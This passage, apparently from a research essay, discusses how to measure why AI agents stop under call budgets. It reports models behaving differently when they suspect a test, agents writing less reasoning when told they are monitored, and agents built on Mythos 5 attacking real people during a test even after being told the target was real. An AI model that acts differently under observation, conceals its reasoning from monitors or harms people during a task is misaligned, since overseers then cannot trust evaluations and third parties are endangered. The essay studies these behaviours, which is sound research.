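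Counting the runs in which a model suspects a test does not show whether suspicion changes its behaviour, because the model could suspect a test every time and still stop at exactly the same point. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema makes this point about the safety report for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's judges concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives hardly any estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

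Searching the reasoning for words like "test" will also miss some cases. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's finding that agents write down less of their reasoning when they know they are being monitored. An experimenter who tells the agent that its log is under review may therefore see less suspicion only because the agent wrote less.

More realistic tasks should help. AISI summarized anonymous tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them through its test scaffold, which let it separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion with other causes. Someone running a budget experiment could do the same with real jobs. If the agent stops at call 40 on an invented bridge search and at call 70 on a real one of similar difficulty, the invented task may be affecting the result.

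### Longer runs and longer contexts

A bigger budget lets the agent make more calls, which also makes the conversation longer. If an agent stops at call 80, it may have found enough, or it may be reacting to the amount of text in the conversation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Cognition's product.

*When to Forget* (2026) shows how to vary the text of an agent's conversation while keeping the files and other surroundings the same. It continued one checkpoint in three versions. The first kept a block of failed attempts in the conversation, the second replaced the block with a summary, and the third removed it. A study of stopping can test each of the first two versions with 20 and with 200 calls remaining. If the agent continues longer with the summary in both cases, the length or content of the conversation was making it stop sooner.

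A summary still changes both length and content, because it shortens the text and removes reminders of failure. A fourth version could summarize the failures and add neutral text to restore the original length. If the agent then stops early again, length is the more likely cause.

### Models that nobody outside can retrain

Outside researchers can carry out most of the protocol on a closed model. They choose the prompt, tools and caps, and the methods in *Knowing When to Intervene* need only the agent's inputs and outputs. Copying the agent is harder if the company hides part of the model's reasoning, because the copy then starts without some of the text the original had.

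AISI investigated why agents built on Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during a test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it restarted the model from one standard summary of the earlier run. When it edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. A budget experimenter could likewise restart an agent from a standard summary and change only the budget or score stated in it. But an agent that reads a summary is not in quite the same position as the agent that stopped, so the experimenter should first check, on an open model, that restarts from a summary and from the full conversation lead to similar stopping rates.

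Testing whether a training cap caused a model's habit of stopping requires retraining the model. Comparing a company's successive models doesn't isolate the cap's effect, because a new release usually also differs from the last one in its data, size and rewards. Experiments on open-weight models can show that caps can produce such a habit, but not that they did so in a particular closed model. An outsider could therefore establish that a closed model stops after about 40 calls on tasks of every difficulty, whatever the stakes and the scaffold, but only the company could test whether a training cap was the reason.
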